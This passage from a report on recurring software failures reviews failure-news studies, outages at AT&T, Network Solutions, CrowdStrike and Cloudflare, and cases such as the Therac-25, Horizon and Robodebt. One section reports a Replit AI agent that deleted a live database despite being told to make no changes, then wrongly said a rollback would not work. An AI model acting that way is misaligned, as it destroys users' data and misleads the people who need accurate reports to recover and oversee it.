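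Such records exist for some industries. Kuhn (1997) analysed outages in the public telephone network and found that software errors caused only 2% of the downtime, although the network relied heavily on software. Overloads caused 44%. Records for online services are sparser. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), an open collection of availability data for web, cloud and gaming services, notes in its introduction that little public data on their reliability existed. Its data would help with a similar question about the 2020s, but they are too recent to explain what happened to newspapers after 2000.

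### What the FAIL system found

*Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development* (Anandayuvaraj and Davis, 2022) analysed 22 news reports of failures in internet-connected devices by hand. The fourth study, *FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues, 2024), used a language model, GPT-3.5, to do similar work on thousands of articles. Processing 13 years of news cost $590, or about 25 cents per incident.

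The system searched Google News for articles published by 11 large outlets from 2010 to 2022, using 13 terms such as "software bug" and "software crash". It found 137,427 articles, and the model classified about 6,400 of them as reports of a software failure. More than a third of those had too little detail to analyse, and discarding them left 4,184. The system then merged reports of the same event, which left 2,457 incidents, and the model labelled the causes and effects of each.

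The number of incidents per year rose fourfold, from 71 in 2010 to 286 in 2022. But the number of Google News search results rose almost as much, from 3,999 to 15,082. There were 18 incidents per thousand search results in 2010 and 19 in 2022, with no steady trend in between. Most of the apparent increase in incidents could be due to Google News returning more articles.

The researchers compared the model's work with that of two human analysts. The analysts rejected 11 of the 61 test articles that the model had accepted as reports of software failures. The system mostly grouped articles by incident correctly, but it merged many unrelated cyberattacks into an incident about Sony's PlayStation network. The model did worst on non-technical causes, such as management decisions, where it found 68% of the facts that the analysts had found. The analysts also had trouble with these causes and agreed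 with each other on only 40% of the facts. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suspected that the difficulty came from the articles, because journalists can see effects more easily than causes. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still lack any information that the articles left out.

The model labeled 85% of the incidents as recurring, which is the result most relevant to RISKS. It used this label when the articles contained evidence of a similar incident, either at the same organization (77% of incidents) or at another one (53%). This report's definition of recurrence is much stricter, because it also requires that a remedy was already public. Under the model's test, two incidents could count as similar just because both companies had been hacked. The model could also have missed recurrences, since a journalist in a hurry may not mention an earlier case. The 85% figure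 is good evidence that journalists can often point to an earlier failure, but it does not show how many of the failures a known precaution would have prevented.

### Did the consequences get worse?

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues also compared their results with those of Ko and colleagues, and concluded that the consequences of software failures had become more severe. The figures do look dramatic. (A story can have more than one consequence.)

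| Consequence | Ko and colleagues, 1980–2012 | FAIL, 2010–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Delay | 40.4% | 21% |
| Loss of property, money or data | 12.5% | 66% |
| Physical harm | 1.0% | 13% |
| Death | 1.2% | 5% |

The two groups searched for different things, which complicates the comparison. FAIL's search terms brought in cyberattacks, which a search for "glitch" mostly misses, and half of its incidents involved malicious intent. About 40% of its incidents were attacks that affected only property. Removing them would cut the share of incidents with property loss from 66% to about 43%. But the share with no consequence would rise only from 5% to 8%, so attacks cannot explain why that figure is so low.

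The filter for detail probably explains more. A short article about a ticket machine that stopped working for an hour would probably lack the detail needed for a failure analysis, so FAIL would tend to discard it, while Ko and colleagues would have kept it. At the extreme, if every article that FAIL discarded at this step had described a harmless failure, a little under 40% of its software-failure articles would have described failures with no consequence. The choice of outlets may have had a similar effect, since a fault in a small town's tax software might make the local paper but not CNN.

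The groups also defined loss differently in practice. Ko and colleagues counted a loss only if somebody lost money, goods or data permanently. FAIL describes two of its incidents in detail, and the model labelled both as affecting property. In one, parking machines in Worcester, England, charged an estimated 1,500 drivers more than once. In the other, a Missouri government website exposed the Social Security numbers of about 100,000 school employees. If the drivers got their money back and nobody misused the numbers, neither case would meet Ko's definition. Even with a shared definition, FAIL's two analysts agreed on consequences only 65% of the time.

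Both studies cover January 2010 to July 2012, so comparing their results for those months is a simple way to test whether failures became more severe over time. If they did, the two methods should give similar results for that period, and FAIL's incidents should become more severe between 2010 and 2022. If FAIL already finds far more severe consequences in the shared months, the difference comes from the method. FAIL's researchers could also have run their labelling prompts on Ko's articles. They used 536 of those articles to test how well FAIL grouped reports, but did not report using them to compare consequences.

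Ko's own data are better evidence of a trend, because one group coded the whole period the same way. The odds that a story reported physical harm rose by about 9% a year, and the odds that it reported lost access to food or shelter rose by about 16%. The odds that it reported a death did not change significantly. But these odds reflect the share of stories, which can rise even if the failures don't change. Suppose 1,000 software failures happen each year and ten of them injure someone. If journalists report those ten and 490 minor failures one year, 2% of the stories involve injuries. If they report all ten injuries but only 90 minor failures in a later year, 10% do.

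The comparison between the two studies is not evidence that consequences have become more severe. They may well have, since more cars, hospitals and power grids depend on software than in 1980.

### Mechanisms and victims, but not rates

The counts are most reliable for showing which failure mechanisms exist. One well-documented case is enough to show that hospital staff can repeat by hand a correction their software has already made, or that pilots can confuse an angle with a speed. A larger collection mainly makes it more likely that somebody has noticed a given mechanism.

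News reports are also fairly good at showing who gets hurt and how, because journalists look for victims. The stories in Ko's study include people who relied on automated telephone warnings of tornadoes and wildfires but did not receive them, and welfare recipients whose food stamps were delayed. A designer of warning systems can use the example of the missed warnings without knowing how common such failures are.

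The causes given in reports are less reliable. Ko and colleagues attribute the Dhahran deaths to a requirements problem in radar detection, while MacKenzie, who had read the technical investigations, traced them to a missing step in a software upgrade. Newspapers can also get a cause wrong even when citing an expert's study. The *Sunday Times* once reported that research by Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, showed that software flaws and computer errors had contributed to at least 30 accidents and dangerous incidents. Two weeks later it printed a correction saying that his studies did not show that a malfunction had caused them, so anyone who had coded the first article would have put 30 cases in the wrong category.

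Comparisons between industries have a related weakness. *Exploring the extent of similarities in software failures across industries using LLMs* (2024) sorted a database of failure news by industry and found that some types of failure are significantly more common in particular industries. That could help a bank's engineers decide what to read about first. But the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest, and the public is more interested in some industries than others.

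Newer studies of AI systems have started to use reports from users instead of journalists. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that people reported when running or adapting three families of open language models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, on their own equipment. It concluded that the supporting software was fragile. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted users' complaints about language models into types, including invented facts, repetitive loops and forgotten context. These sources include everyday failures that no newspaper would print, but they miss invented facts that users believe, because those users don't know anything went wrong. Counts of complaints, like counts of news stories, also don't measure exposure.

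To address these problems, MacKenzie argued that public agencies should collect the data systematically across industries. He pointed to a British Computer Society proposal for a register of safety-related computer systems, whose operators would have to report faults. With mandatory reporting, failures could enter the record even if no journalist took an interest in them. The register would also show how many such systems were in use, a first step toward measuring exposure.

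## Failed launches, faulty updates and outages that spread

The payroll company whose update counted hours after midnight as zero got off lightly, because a clerk could still correct the totals. Suppose instead that it sells its program to ten thousand employers and sends them all the update on the same night, and that the update also breaks the part of the program that downloads corrections. Several of the largest computer outages have followed roughly this course:

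1. Someone makes a change, and the tests miss the fault in it or fail to stop the release.
2. The change goes live everywhere at once.
3. The fault reaches other systems through something they share, such as a data file, a network or a supplier.
4. The failure disables the tools that people need to undo it.

Better testing can prevent some of these failures, and other measures can limit the damage when tests miss a fault. In a *staged release*, a few machines get the change first, and the rest get it only if those machines keep working. A *rollback* returns a system to the last version that worked. An *independent backup path* is a way into the system that does not rely on the parts that have failed, such as a separate login.

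### AT&T in 1990

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed for nine hours. More than 50 million calls, almost half of those placed, did not connect, according to Burke's student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995).

The outage began with a minor hardware problem in a New York switch, a computer that routes calls. The switch stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it reset itself, and signaled connected switches to hold their calls. This was routine, and callers would not normally notice.

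A month earlier AT&T had changed how its switches signalled that they had recovered from a fault. Previously, a switch announced its recovery and its neighbours double-checked. The new program dropped this exchange to save time, so the next call from New York marked the switch there as working again. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays this explanation from a trade magazine's interview with an AT&T director. A neighbour needed several seconds to update its records, and if two calls arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged its data and it shut down to reset. When it recovered, it sent out its own burst of calls, which caused the same failure in other switches.

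All 114 switches had the new program. Each switch had a spare processor, but the spare ran the same program and failed in the same way. Engineers eventually stabilized the network by cutting the number of messages between switches, and they put the old program back the next day, according to the company's official report, which Kemp (1990) posted as *AT&T Crash Statement*.

A short staged release would probably not have helped, because the faulty program had been running in every switch for a month, including the busy Christmas season, before the right combination of events triggered the failure. Leaving the old program in half of the switches for several months would have limited the damage, since those switches would still have double-checked. But the company would have had to run two versions of a complicated program at once, and it is not obvious that a telephone company in 1990 should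 have known to do that.

### The .com and .net files in 1997

The failure of 17 July 1997 was easier to prevent. Network Solutions kept the master directory that computers used to find internet addresses ending in .com and .net. It produced a new version every night, and that night a database failure corrupted the files. An automatic check raised the alarm, but an administrator released the files anyway at about 2:30 a.m., as Holtzman (1997), a company vice-president, acknowledged in *NSI bulletin 097-004*. More than a million addresses stopped working for many users.

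Eight other directory servers, run by universities, companies and government agencies, copied the bad files automatically. *Internet Glitch Reveals System's Pervasiveness, Vulnerability* (Wayner, 1997) reports that Network Solutions issued corrected files by 6:30 a.m. but had to notify the other servers' operators individually, and that NASA's server needed more than an hour to download a new copy. At least one server was still giving out bad data at about 2 p.m., according to a message on NANOG (1997), a mailing list for network operators.

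The nine servers could back one another up if a machine broke, but all nine took their data from the same place, so they gave no protection against bad data. The owner of a small rival directory with its own database boasted that its users had no trouble.

RISKS covered the outage while it was happening. Daniel Pouzzner emailed from New York before 6 a.m., and had to look up SRI's address through Stanford University's servers for the message to be delivered (RISKS Digest, 1997). Neumann told Wayner that people would see this type of problem "replicated ad nauseum". A simple remedy was to keep using the previous day's file whenever a new one failed its check, which would have left the directory one day out of date.

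### CrowdStrike in 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent its Windows customers a file of new detection rules, and the computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the software on the computer mistakenly supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never looked for it. When one of the new rules did need it, the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

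CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release was also written for 21 items, and it passed the file. The company's automated tests missed the fault for the same reason that the earlier rules had not exposed it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that the company did not run each new set of rules through the software that would read them. Loading the file on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the fault.

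Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it fetched the correction, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number to come back online.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated the rules as data and sent them to everyone at once.

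A close precedent came in April 2010, when the security company McAfee sent out an update that mistook a normal part of Windows XP for a virus, as US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) confirmed at the time. Businesses had a tool for distributing McAfee's updates to all their computers. It spread the bad update faster and then could not undo it, because the computers had lost their network connections, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. McAfee blamed a change in its "quality assurance environment", as IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported.

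### Cloudflare in 2025, and in 2019

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. As part of this filtering, a machine learning model estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The model relies on a list of traits, which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to every machine in its network.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed permissions in the database used to generate a list of traits. The change caused the database to return duplicate entries, which pushed the list past the software's limit of 200 traits. The software crashed instead of rejecting the list. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites got error pages from about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06, according to Cloudflare (2025).

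The engineers had been introducing the database change gradually, but this didn't help because the database's output went to the whole network at once. The gradual change also made the problem harder to diagnose. The list sometimes came from an updated part of the database and sometimes from an old part, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff suspected an attack. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panels, because the login page depended on the failed network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explained a month later that the company's own staff had trouble getting to the tools they needed.

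Much of this had happened at Cloudflare before. On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a new rule for blocking attacks, and a search pattern in it used up the processors on every machine. Traffic fell by about 80%. Staff could not log in to the control panel to switch the rule off, because the login system also ran on Cloudflare. The outage lasted 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) lists what went wrong, including that the company released software in stages but sent rules everywhere in seconds. Cloudflare said it would now stage rules too, except in emergencies, and that it believed "such an outage will never recur".

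Cloudflare's promise covered attack-blocking rules, and the file that failed in 2025 listed traits for a different product, so the company may have kept its promise. The 2025 outage still counts as a recurrence because a staged release would have caught both faults.

Another outage came less than three weeks later, on 5 December 2025, when Cloudflare hurried out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company then put other work aside. By spring 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes in stages, and had set its systems to keep using the last good file if a new one was unreadable. It had also built backup logins for 18 essential services and practised using them with more than 200 staff, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026).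 These are the right remedies, and they go well beyond the 2019 list. It is unclear whether they will last, since Cloudflare also went more than six years without an outage of that size after the 2019 fixes, and then had another.

| Outage | How long it lasted | Remedies already public | Why they did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, January 1990 | 9 hours | Rollback, spare processors | The spares ran the same program, and engineers did not know the cause at first |
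| .com and .net, July 1997 | 4 hours until corrected files, over 11 on at least one server | Automatic checks, rollback | An administrator could override the check, and the other servers copied the files |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal, 10 days until about 99% of computers were back | Staged release, rollback | CrowdStrike staged its software but not its rules, and crashed computers needed repair |
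| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | Staged release, rollback, backup logins | Cloudflare had not extended staging to all configuration files, and login tools still depended on the network |

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures are the clearest recurrences. Both companies knew the remedy, since they used it every week on their own software. But they treated data separately from code and released it through a faster, less cautious procedure, even though a bad data file can crash a computer as easily as a bad program can.

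### What the operators recorded

Famous outages are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, and operators' own records are better. Since 1992, American telephone companies have had to report every outage that affects more than 30,000 customers to the Federal Communications Commission, which is close to the mandatory reporting MacKenzie wanted. Kuhn's *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997) covers the first two years of reports, from April 1992 to March 1994. It measures each outage in customer minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the outage's length in minutes.

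| Cause | Share of outages | Share of customer minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by telephone company staff | 25% | 14% |
| Mistakes by others, mostly cut cables | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 19% | 7% |
| Software failures | 14% | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 11% | 18% |
| Overloads | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 1% | 1% |

Software's 2% share is less reassuring than it looks because the figure for overloads is too high. The reports count everyone an overloaded facility served, including people whose calls went through. Without overloads, software's share is nearly 4%.

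Kuhn classed botched upgrades and configuration changes as staff mistakes. Eight such outages accounted for 871 million customer minutes, almost two and a half times as many as all 44 software failures together. A study of faulty updates should include them.

The period studied also affects the result. A single mistyped character in 1991 left 12 million telephone subscribers without service, according to an article by the consultant Robert Charette. Half an hour of that outage would come to 360 million customer minutes, slightly more than the total for all software failures in Kuhn's two years of records. Those records start too late to include it or the AT&T failure of 1990. When a few rare events cause most of the damage, a two-year period without one can make their cause look minor.

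Internet services show a similar pattern. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) used the internal records of three large, unnamed services to analyse 138 failures that users could have noticed. Operator error was the leading cause at two services, and network problems caused 76% of failures at the third. At each service, most operator errors were configuration mistakes.

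Hardware and software components failed more often than operators made errors, but spare machines usually took over before users noticed. Spares did little against operator errors, because operators tend to edit files that control the whole service, and a spare machine reads the same bad file. The nine directory servers failed together in 1997 for much the same reason.

The researchers also asked what would have helped with 40 failures at one of the services. Continually testing the live system, for example by sending an email and checking that it arrived, would have prevented or lessened 26 of them. Adding more spares would have helped with nine. The researchers made these judgements in hindsight, and warned that live tests are hard to write and need changing whenever the service changes. But tests before release can also miss problems, because the test machines tend to be set up slightly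 differently from the real ones.

Some of the failures were also hard to undo. One operator accidentally shut down three of six servers, and somebody had to travel to the building because the company could not turn them back on remotely. Another service lost its entire database of problem reports while the researchers were studying it, a failure similar to the Macomb and Idaho entries in Neumann's index. Its tape backup had not worked for a year and a half when the disk with the main copy failed, and that same evening an operator unknowingly wiped the machine that held the other copy.

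### Why most telephone software faults stayed small

Kuhn attributed the telephone network's reliability partly to *loose coupling*, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Two parts of a system are loosely coupled if there is some slack between them, so that a problem in one does not immediately cause a problem in the other. A telephone call can take many routes, so if one switch fails, the others send calls around it. A failure that lasts a few seconds drops only a few calls, whereas a failure that short could be fatal in an aircraft that relies on software to move its control surfaces.

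The slack also gave people time to act. Operators watched the switches around the clock, and manufacturers could correct a switch's software from thousands of miles away. A restart was often enough to fix the problem temporarily. The average software outage lasted about two hours, and the network as a whole was available more than 99.999% of the time.

However, switches can only route around a failed neighbour if they keep exchanging messages about which switches are working, and the 1990 failure spread through those messages. Recovery code is also hard to test, because it runs only when something else has gone wrong. In Kuhn's data, 31 of the 44 software failures happened in recovery mode.

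Loose coupling therefore protects against a fault in one switch much better than against a fault that all the switches have. The computers that crashed in July 2024 shared a supplier, which updated all of them within 78 minutes. They were otherwise hardly coupled, since a hospital's computers did not depend on an airline's and no crash spread from one to the other.

### Projects that fail at launch

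A new system can fail in the same way as an update, but the change is much larger. It is also harder to roll back, because the organization may have already switched off the old system or dismissed the people who ran it.

In *Why Software Fails*, Charette (2005) estimated that organizations abandon 5% to 15% of computing projects before or shortly after delivery and, based on decades of consulting experience, 15% to 20% of those with budgets of $10 million or more. The London Stock Exchange, for instance, spent seven years and $600 million on a system for settling share trades, then scrapped it. Such failures waste money, but the public mostly does not have to use the abandoned systems.

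Projects that do launch can cause wider trouble. When the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's automated its supply chain, goods got stuck in its depots, and it had to hire about 3,000 clerks to stock the shelves by hand. The company wrote off $526 million. Denver's new airport opened late because of its automated baggage system, which still damaged luggage after the contractor had finished building the system.

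Charette listed twelve common factors in failed projects, including unrealistic goals, badly defined requirements and commercial pressure. The list is sensible, but it comes from looking at failures. Charette also wrote that most projects run late and over budget, so unrealistic goals must be common in successful projects too. Finding out which factors matter would require comparing failed projects with successful ones.

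In 2015 Charette and Joshua Romero, a former IEEE Spectrum editor, reviewed ten years of failures for the magazine. They said they had "handpicked the most interesting and illustrative examples" from a blog that had itself covered only a small fraction of all failures. They also said that nobody could tell whether failures had become more frequent, though the total consequences seemed worse. Cases chosen this way cannot show a change in frequency. They also make the claim about worse consequences doubtful, since a collection of striking failures will contain severe ones whatever the trend. The review found that the risk factors had not changed since 2005, which one would expect if the same person was picking the cases with the same list in mind.

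Charette returned to the subject in IEEE Spectrum in November 2025, writing that yearly spending on information technology had more than tripled in twenty years, after inflation, while success rates had not markedly improved. One of the main cases was Phoenix, a payroll system for Canada's federal employees. To save money, its managers cut back testing and cancelled a pilot with a single department, and the government then paid a large share of its staff wrongly for years. A pilot is a staged release under another name. (The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system also launched with serious faults, but most of the harm came later, from people who believed its figures.)

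Charette's articles are good evidence that organizations still skip precautions that were well known in 2005, but they cannot show whether a typical project has become safer.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, services failed at Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines, several banks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), all within about a week. In *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the outages unrelated and attributed their timing to coincidence, although many people suspected a common cause. A database should therefore list them as separate incidents, and should not put them in one failure class until their operators explain the mechanisms.

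Schneier's general explanation was that spare capacity, backups and careful testing cost money now and bring in no revenue, so a company will spend too little on them if its customers bear most of the losses from an outage. He blamed shareholder capitalism and private equity in particular, and called for regulation with meaningful fines.

Cloudflare's history supports part of this. Before 2026 its teams could stage their configuration changes, but doing so took each team a lot of work, and many did not. The company built a common tool for it only after two global outages. But two of Schneier's examples, the FAA and the NSA, are government agencies without shareholders, and fines and antitrust enforcement would do little to stop agencies from neglecting maintenance.

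A competing explanation is that AI has made updates more dangerous by making them more urgent. AI systems now find security flaws quickly, and organizations are racing to patch them before attackers exploit them. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that this rush can cause glitches, and that the US director of national intelligence had attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The director's statement is some evidence, but outsiders cannot check it, and Schneier thought the public would probably never learn the details. Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage.

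The older cases make the patching explanation plausible. The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures and all three Cloudflare failures involved security systems that their makers updated quickly to keep up with attackers. More flaws to fix would mean more of these quick updates.

The two explanations fit together better than they first appear to:

serious outages = urgent changes × share with a serious fault × share of those faults that get past the safeguards

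Suppose a company makes 100 urgent changes a year, one in 100 has a serious fault, and half of those faults get past the safeguards. It will have an outage every two years on average. If AI triples the number of changes, it will have three every two years. If the company then spends enough on staged releases to stop nine in ten faults instead of half, the rate falls to about one every three years, below the original rate. Pressure to patch affects the number of changes, while the economic pressures Schneier describes mostly affect the safeguards.

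The only evidence for the patching explanation in November 2026 is one outage at a secretive agency. Schneier's explanation is better supported as a reason infrastructure is fragile in general, but it does little to explain why so much of it failed in the same week, for which coincidence remains the best explanation.

Staging urgent patches also has a drawback, since the last customers to receive them stay exposed for longer. But the delay can be short. The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare appeared within minutes, so even an hour's delay would have given staff time to stop the rollout.

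### An AI agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs programs for its users. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, according to Lemkin's posts on the social network X. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

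The case repeats most of the mechanism on a small scale. Nobody had tested the commands on a copy, and they took effect immediately on the real data. They could reach that data because the agent's development work and the live application shared a database. The rollback tool still worked, but Lemkin could have lost the use of it if he had believed the agent's wrong answer. The damage did not spread to other customers.

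Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction to the agent. In 1997, an administrator at Network Solutions could likewise release the files despite the alarm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Software teams had been doing that for decades before AI agents existed, so the deletion was a recurrence of an old failure, even though an AI agent carried it out.

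## Wrong outputs that people trusted

Jason Lemkin recovered his database because he tried the rollback after Replit's agent had told him it would not work. Many people in his position would have believed the computer. Suppose a nurse who works nights complains about her pay to a clerk at the payroll company. The clerk opens her record, sees 24 hours, and tells her she must have miscounted. The program is wrong, but nothing on the screen indicates an error, so the clerk presumes the computer is right. That presumption causes much of the harm, because a complaint is often the first evidence of a fault. If the clerk dismisses it, nobody looks for the error and the company keeps underpaying her.

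A large share of the recorded failures involve people trusting wrong outputs. MacKenzie attributed far more deaths to problems in how people and computers interacted than to software errors alone.

### The Therac-25

In an early "Inside Risks" column, Jonathan Jacky singled out the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. American and Canadian hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson noted in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place, so the standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, relies on lawsuits and regulators' files.

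The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam about 100 times stronger, which hit a metal target and then passed through a filter that weakened it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam while the turntable was in the electron position.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. This was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She went back, corrected the letter and pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen then showed the settings as verified.

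The program ran several tasks at once. One task had already taken the X-ray settings and begun adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. That task was supposed to restart if the operator changed anything in that time, but it stopped checking for changes after the first magnet. Another task read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault appeared only with operators who had become fast enough at their job to correct the letter quickly.

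The Therac-25 stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The hospital's documents explained this only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose too high or too low. The display showed 6 of 202 units delivered, because the overdose had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she had after many harmless stops. Such stops were common, and staff at another clinic saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know the patient was trying to get up. He had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and he died five months later.

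An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine's fuses blew up to three times a week whenever new students started using it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the form. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL had left many such *interlocks* out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, and on that machine the error killed people. The company's safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

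AECL also kept telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It then claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a strange burn, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed this partly because of the claimed safety improvement. AECL's engineers told the hospital in Tyler that they knew of no other overdoses and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second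 man received a fatal overdose.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. He had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it required fast typing.

The Canadian regulator had asked AECL the previous November to make operators reset the machine after a dose-rate malfunction instead of pressing a single key. AECL had only reduced the number of key presses allowed from five to three. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, that engineers still often replaced hardware interlocks with software and widely believed that software does not fail.

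A cancer hospital in Panama repeated much of the pattern in 2000 and 2001. Its planning program accepted only four of the metal blocks that shield healthy tissue, but the doctors wanted to use five, so the physicists found a way to enter several blocks as one. When they entered the blocks in a certain way, the program calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been and gave no warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated and found that 28 patients had received overdoses, and a court later convicted two of the physicists. The case counts as a recurrence because checking computed doses by hand was already a standard precaution and would have exposed the error.

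### Horizon and Robodebt

In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, were liable for their branches' losses. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

Some of the missing money had never existed. In one fault, the screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key silently recorded the delivery again. In 2015, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 delivery as £32,000 this way, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Pressing Enter again is a natural response to a frozen screen, just as pressing "P" is on a machine that stops forty times a day.

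The law made the computer's output hard to challenge. In 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. English courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defence produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu's logs of known errors contained such evidence, but sub-postmasters did not have it. Staff on the Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such trouble.

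More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes bankruptcies, family breakdowns, homelessness and at least seven suicides. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but Horizon's errors became fully public only after 555 sub-postmasters sued and obtained Fujitsu's logs. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, called the Post Office's defence of Horizon "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024, but excluded those secured by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits fraud. The department was still dragging out its reviews of these prosecutions in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster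 prosecutions reviews* (2026).

In 2015, the Australian government began a program, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software did what the government had asked for, but the method was wrong. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

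Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The software spreads her yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She seems to have hidden A$13,000, so she gets a demand for repayment and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

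The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the program started, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled against such debts, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings got little attention and the program could continue. The department gave up averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. A royal commission condemned the program in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

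The government abandoned Robodebt after about four years, but a court did not rule on Horizon's errors for twenty. This is probably partly because anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that a Robodebt figure was wrong, while nobody working at a branch counter could find Horizon's errors. In both cases, the organization already had the information it needed to recognize the errors, but it kept going until a court became involved.

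### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a suspect's picture with a large collection of photographs. Suppose the collection holds 10 million people and the program wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. If the culprit is not in the collection, the search still returns about ten innocent people who all look like the culprit.

This undermines the usual ways of confirming a match. If police put one of the ten in a photo lineup with people who look less like the culprit, a witness will tend to pick the lookalike. Such lineups contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group. In other cases, an officer only compared the two pictures and thought they looked similar.

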